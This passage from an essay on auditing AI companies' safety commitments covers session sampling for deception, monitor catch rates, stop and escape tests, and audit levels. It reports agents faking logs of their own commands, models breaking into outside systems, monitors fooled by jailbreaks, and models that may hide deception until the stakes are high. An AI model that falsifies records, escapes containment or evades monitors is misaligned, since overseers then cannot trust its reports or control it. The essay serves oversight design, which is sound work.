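The logs also have to be accurate. During the same incident, agents learned to fake the record of their own commands, and METR and Redwood found signs of this in roughly 7% of the transcripts they read. A partial remedy is to have the computers that run the commands keep a separate record that the agents can't edit, and to compare the two records.

The reviewer has to draw sessions individually at random. Choosing 100 tasks and reading 30 sessions from each would be quicker, but if agents on the same task behave alike, those 3,000 sessions would reveal little more than 100 would, and the bound would rise to about 3%. Even a proper random sample can miss a failure concentrated in one incident. If agents in 500 out of a million sessions took part in a conspiracy, a reviewer who read 3,000 random sessions and caught half of the failures in them would miss the conspiracy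 entirely 47% of the time.

The company could estimate what share of failures the reviewer will catch by having a separate team plant fake deceptive sessions in the sample. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without seeing a model's reasoning and 80% when they could see it. If the reviewer also caught 80%, the bound after a clean sample would be about 0.13%. But planted deceptions may be easier to spot than real ones, and the most capable models will probably be the best at hiding theirs.

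Finally, the result applies only to the quarter that the reviewer examined. The reviewer chooses sessions afterwards, so the model has no test to recognise, which is a major advantage over staged tasks. But a model could behave well for months and deceive people only when it had a chance to do something that mattered. The reviewer could draw half of the sample from the sessions that matter most, those with access to training code, model weights or the monitoring system. The bound for those sessions would double because it would come from only 1,500 sessions.

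### What it would cost

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes monitoring systems that send tens of cases a week to human reviewers. The sample above would require about 230 reviews a week. If each took 20 minutes, they would occupy two people full time, which any frontier developer could afford. But some agents now work for days, and reading one of those sessions could take much longer. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. Their analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries used about $400,000 of AI computing.

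Reviewers will therefore want AI to do some of the reading, but the AI might miss things too. METR found that simple jailbreaks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR had warned the monitors about the attack. A human should probably read the sessions that the AI flags and a random sample of those it passes.

### Shorter versions for loss of control and power concentration

For loss of control, a company could commit to regular tests of whether people can stop its agents:

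> Each quarter, an outside team will send a stop command, without warning, to 300 randomly chosen agents working in the company. Each agent, and any agent it has started, must stop within one minute. The team will also instruct our most capable model to try to escape from the closed environments where we run agents. If any agent keeps running or any model escapes, we will suspend work in that type of environment until the team confirms a repair.

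Charnock and colleagues recommend similar escape tests and suggest measuring how long an escape goes unnoticed. Such tests could catch ordinary mistakes like the one Anthropic disclosed, in which some of its test machines had internet access when they shouldn't have and models on them broke into the live systems of three organisations. If all 300 agents stop, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. But an agent that stops during routine work might still resist when stopping would defeat its aim. The test also doesn't detect gradual loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

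Power concentration needs a commitment about people:

> We will keep a register of every version of our models that has reduced safeguards or special instructions, recording who uses it and which two officers approved it. Nobody, including the chief executive, may train a model to favour particular people or organisations. Twice a year, an outside auditor will compare the register with our records of training and computing power, and will report any unregistered model to the board and the state attorney general.

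This commitment would make it harder for an insider to build a model with a hidden loyalty. It addresses what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "portfolio blindness", in which an audit approves a company's best-known product and misses a riskier version made for one customer. But the auditor would need reliable records of computing power, which are technically difficult to produce. The commitment also wouldn't stop a government from openly ordering a special version and using it to escape limits on its own power, and an auditor might not have clearance to see that version.

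### Who could check?

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology best but have few staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 people, Apollo has 15 to 20, and the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation employs only a few hundred. Accounting and security firms have more staff and long experience of confidential work, but they know less about how models misbehave.

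Government institutes can test for dangers that involve classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire experts and partly so that no single institution controls the oversight of AI. The second reason matters especially for commitments about the concentration of power, because a government can't credibly audit a promise meant to restrain it.

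Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor doesn't know to ask for, such as sessions missing from the list. They need protection and somebody to tell. SaferAI gave Anthropic's and G42's frameworks 90% each for encouraging staff to speak up, but gave most of the others 10% or less. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal a company's hidden computing power.

### How much an audit can establish

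Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | A model, mostly from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing power, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
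| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, decision and relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors thought the top two levels weren't yet feasible. At level 2, auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit of 3,000 sessions at that level could therefore expose a careless company, but not one that kept its worst sessions off the list. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, but they are frank about how little the cheaper audits can prove.

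### What access have auditors had?

Most outside evaluators have been able to do little more than send a model questions and read its answers, usually for at most a few weeks before release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. The EU's Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which proposes a set of access levels to define it.

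In March, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, the first time outsiders had assessed a frontier developer's internal systems from inside the company. During a later visit to OpenAI, which had tighter limits, METR and Redwood couldn't question the model involved in the break-in or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Both companies' chief executives have since promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

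Charnock and colleagues recommend making these assessments continuous and publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, with limits on redaction similar to those METR now has at Anthropic. If the company left a serious problem unresolved, the evaluator would take it to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. These terms would address the criterion on which all twelve frameworks scored zero.

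Some governments are starting to require outside checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks. If a framework contains few specific promises, the auditor won't have much to check.

### Who pays the auditor?

Most of the money now comes from philanthropists and from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose client can choose a different auditor next year has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. The six companies that must hire auditors by 31 December under the White House accord will also be able to choose their auditors.

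Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They suggest that a nonprofit body, with government approval of its standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. This would answer Desai's question about who audits the auditors. A levy seems the most practical option to me because insurers are still deciding whether to cover these risks.

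### A duty to list every change

An auditor who reads only the current version of a framework won't notice that the company removed a promise last month. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text.

Zhu's proposal would go further than the justification required by California or the changelog required by the EU's Code, since both can be too general to show which promises changed. Google DeepMind would have had to write something like "We removed the figure of 2x and the 2020–2024 baseline from our threshold for AI research, which makes the threshold less precise." The company could still have made the change, but it could hardly have described the change only as sharpening the threshold.

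Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty. But a redline marks a corrected comma and a removed safeguard in the same way, so a company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. A better rule would require companies to publish both a redline and a list, and to keep all earlier versions online. The duty should also cover files that a company replaces without a new version number. Zhu found nine such files, two of them with material changes.

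Companies would still have to decide which changes are material, but a regulator could define "material" by adopting the six dimensions Zhu used to compare versions. The EU's AI Office could start checking now, because companies that sign the Code's safety chapter already send it every update.

### Objections to specific promises

*Companies will game the target.* If failed sessions lead to restrictions, a developer could split its agents' work so that the riskiest parts no longer count as "sessions". It could also train its models on the reviewer's findings, which might teach them to deceive in ways the reviewer doesn't recognise. The commitment should keep sampled sessions out of training and let the reviewer decide what counts as a session. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors choose their own tests and prevent the company from watching them. These measures make gaming harder,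 but a determined company will probably still find a way.

*Early numbers may be wrong.* Nobody knows whether 0.5% is the right limit for deceptive sessions, and Anthropic has already had to abandon a safety margin that it couldn't measure. Auditors' methods may become outdated just as quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A company could give each number an end date and require a review before then. For example, the limit might be 0.5% until the end of 2027, with a public recommendation from the reviewer three months earlier. If nobody completes the review, the limit should become stricter, so that the company can't weaken its promise by doing nothing.

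*Measurable goals will crowd out more important ones.* Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors easily end up focusing on whatever is easiest to assess. A company might spend heavily on reducing false claims about software tests, which are easy to count, and neglect the possibility that a model is quietly sabotaging safety research. I find this the most worrying objection, because a quarterly sample may miss any warning of the worst outcomes. Auditors could reserve part of their time for whatever concerns them most.

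Companies could also accept a duty to justify their major decisions. Before each release, a company would record its evidence, who disagreed, and what finding would change its decision. An auditor could then check whether the company wrote the record before the release, whether the record matches the logs, and whether the company acted if the finding later appeared. The audit couldn't prove that the decision was right.

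*A specific promise can still be weak.* xAI's limit of 50% dishonesty was clear but required almost nothing of the company. Similarly, a developer could promise to review 30 sessions instead of 3,000. Even if all 30 were clean, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

But anyone can do that calculation, compare the result with a rival's and ask for a larger sample, which they can't do with a statement like "We take deception seriously." A company that chooses both the sample size and the limit can always make them easy to meet, so a regulator should eventually set minimum standards for both.
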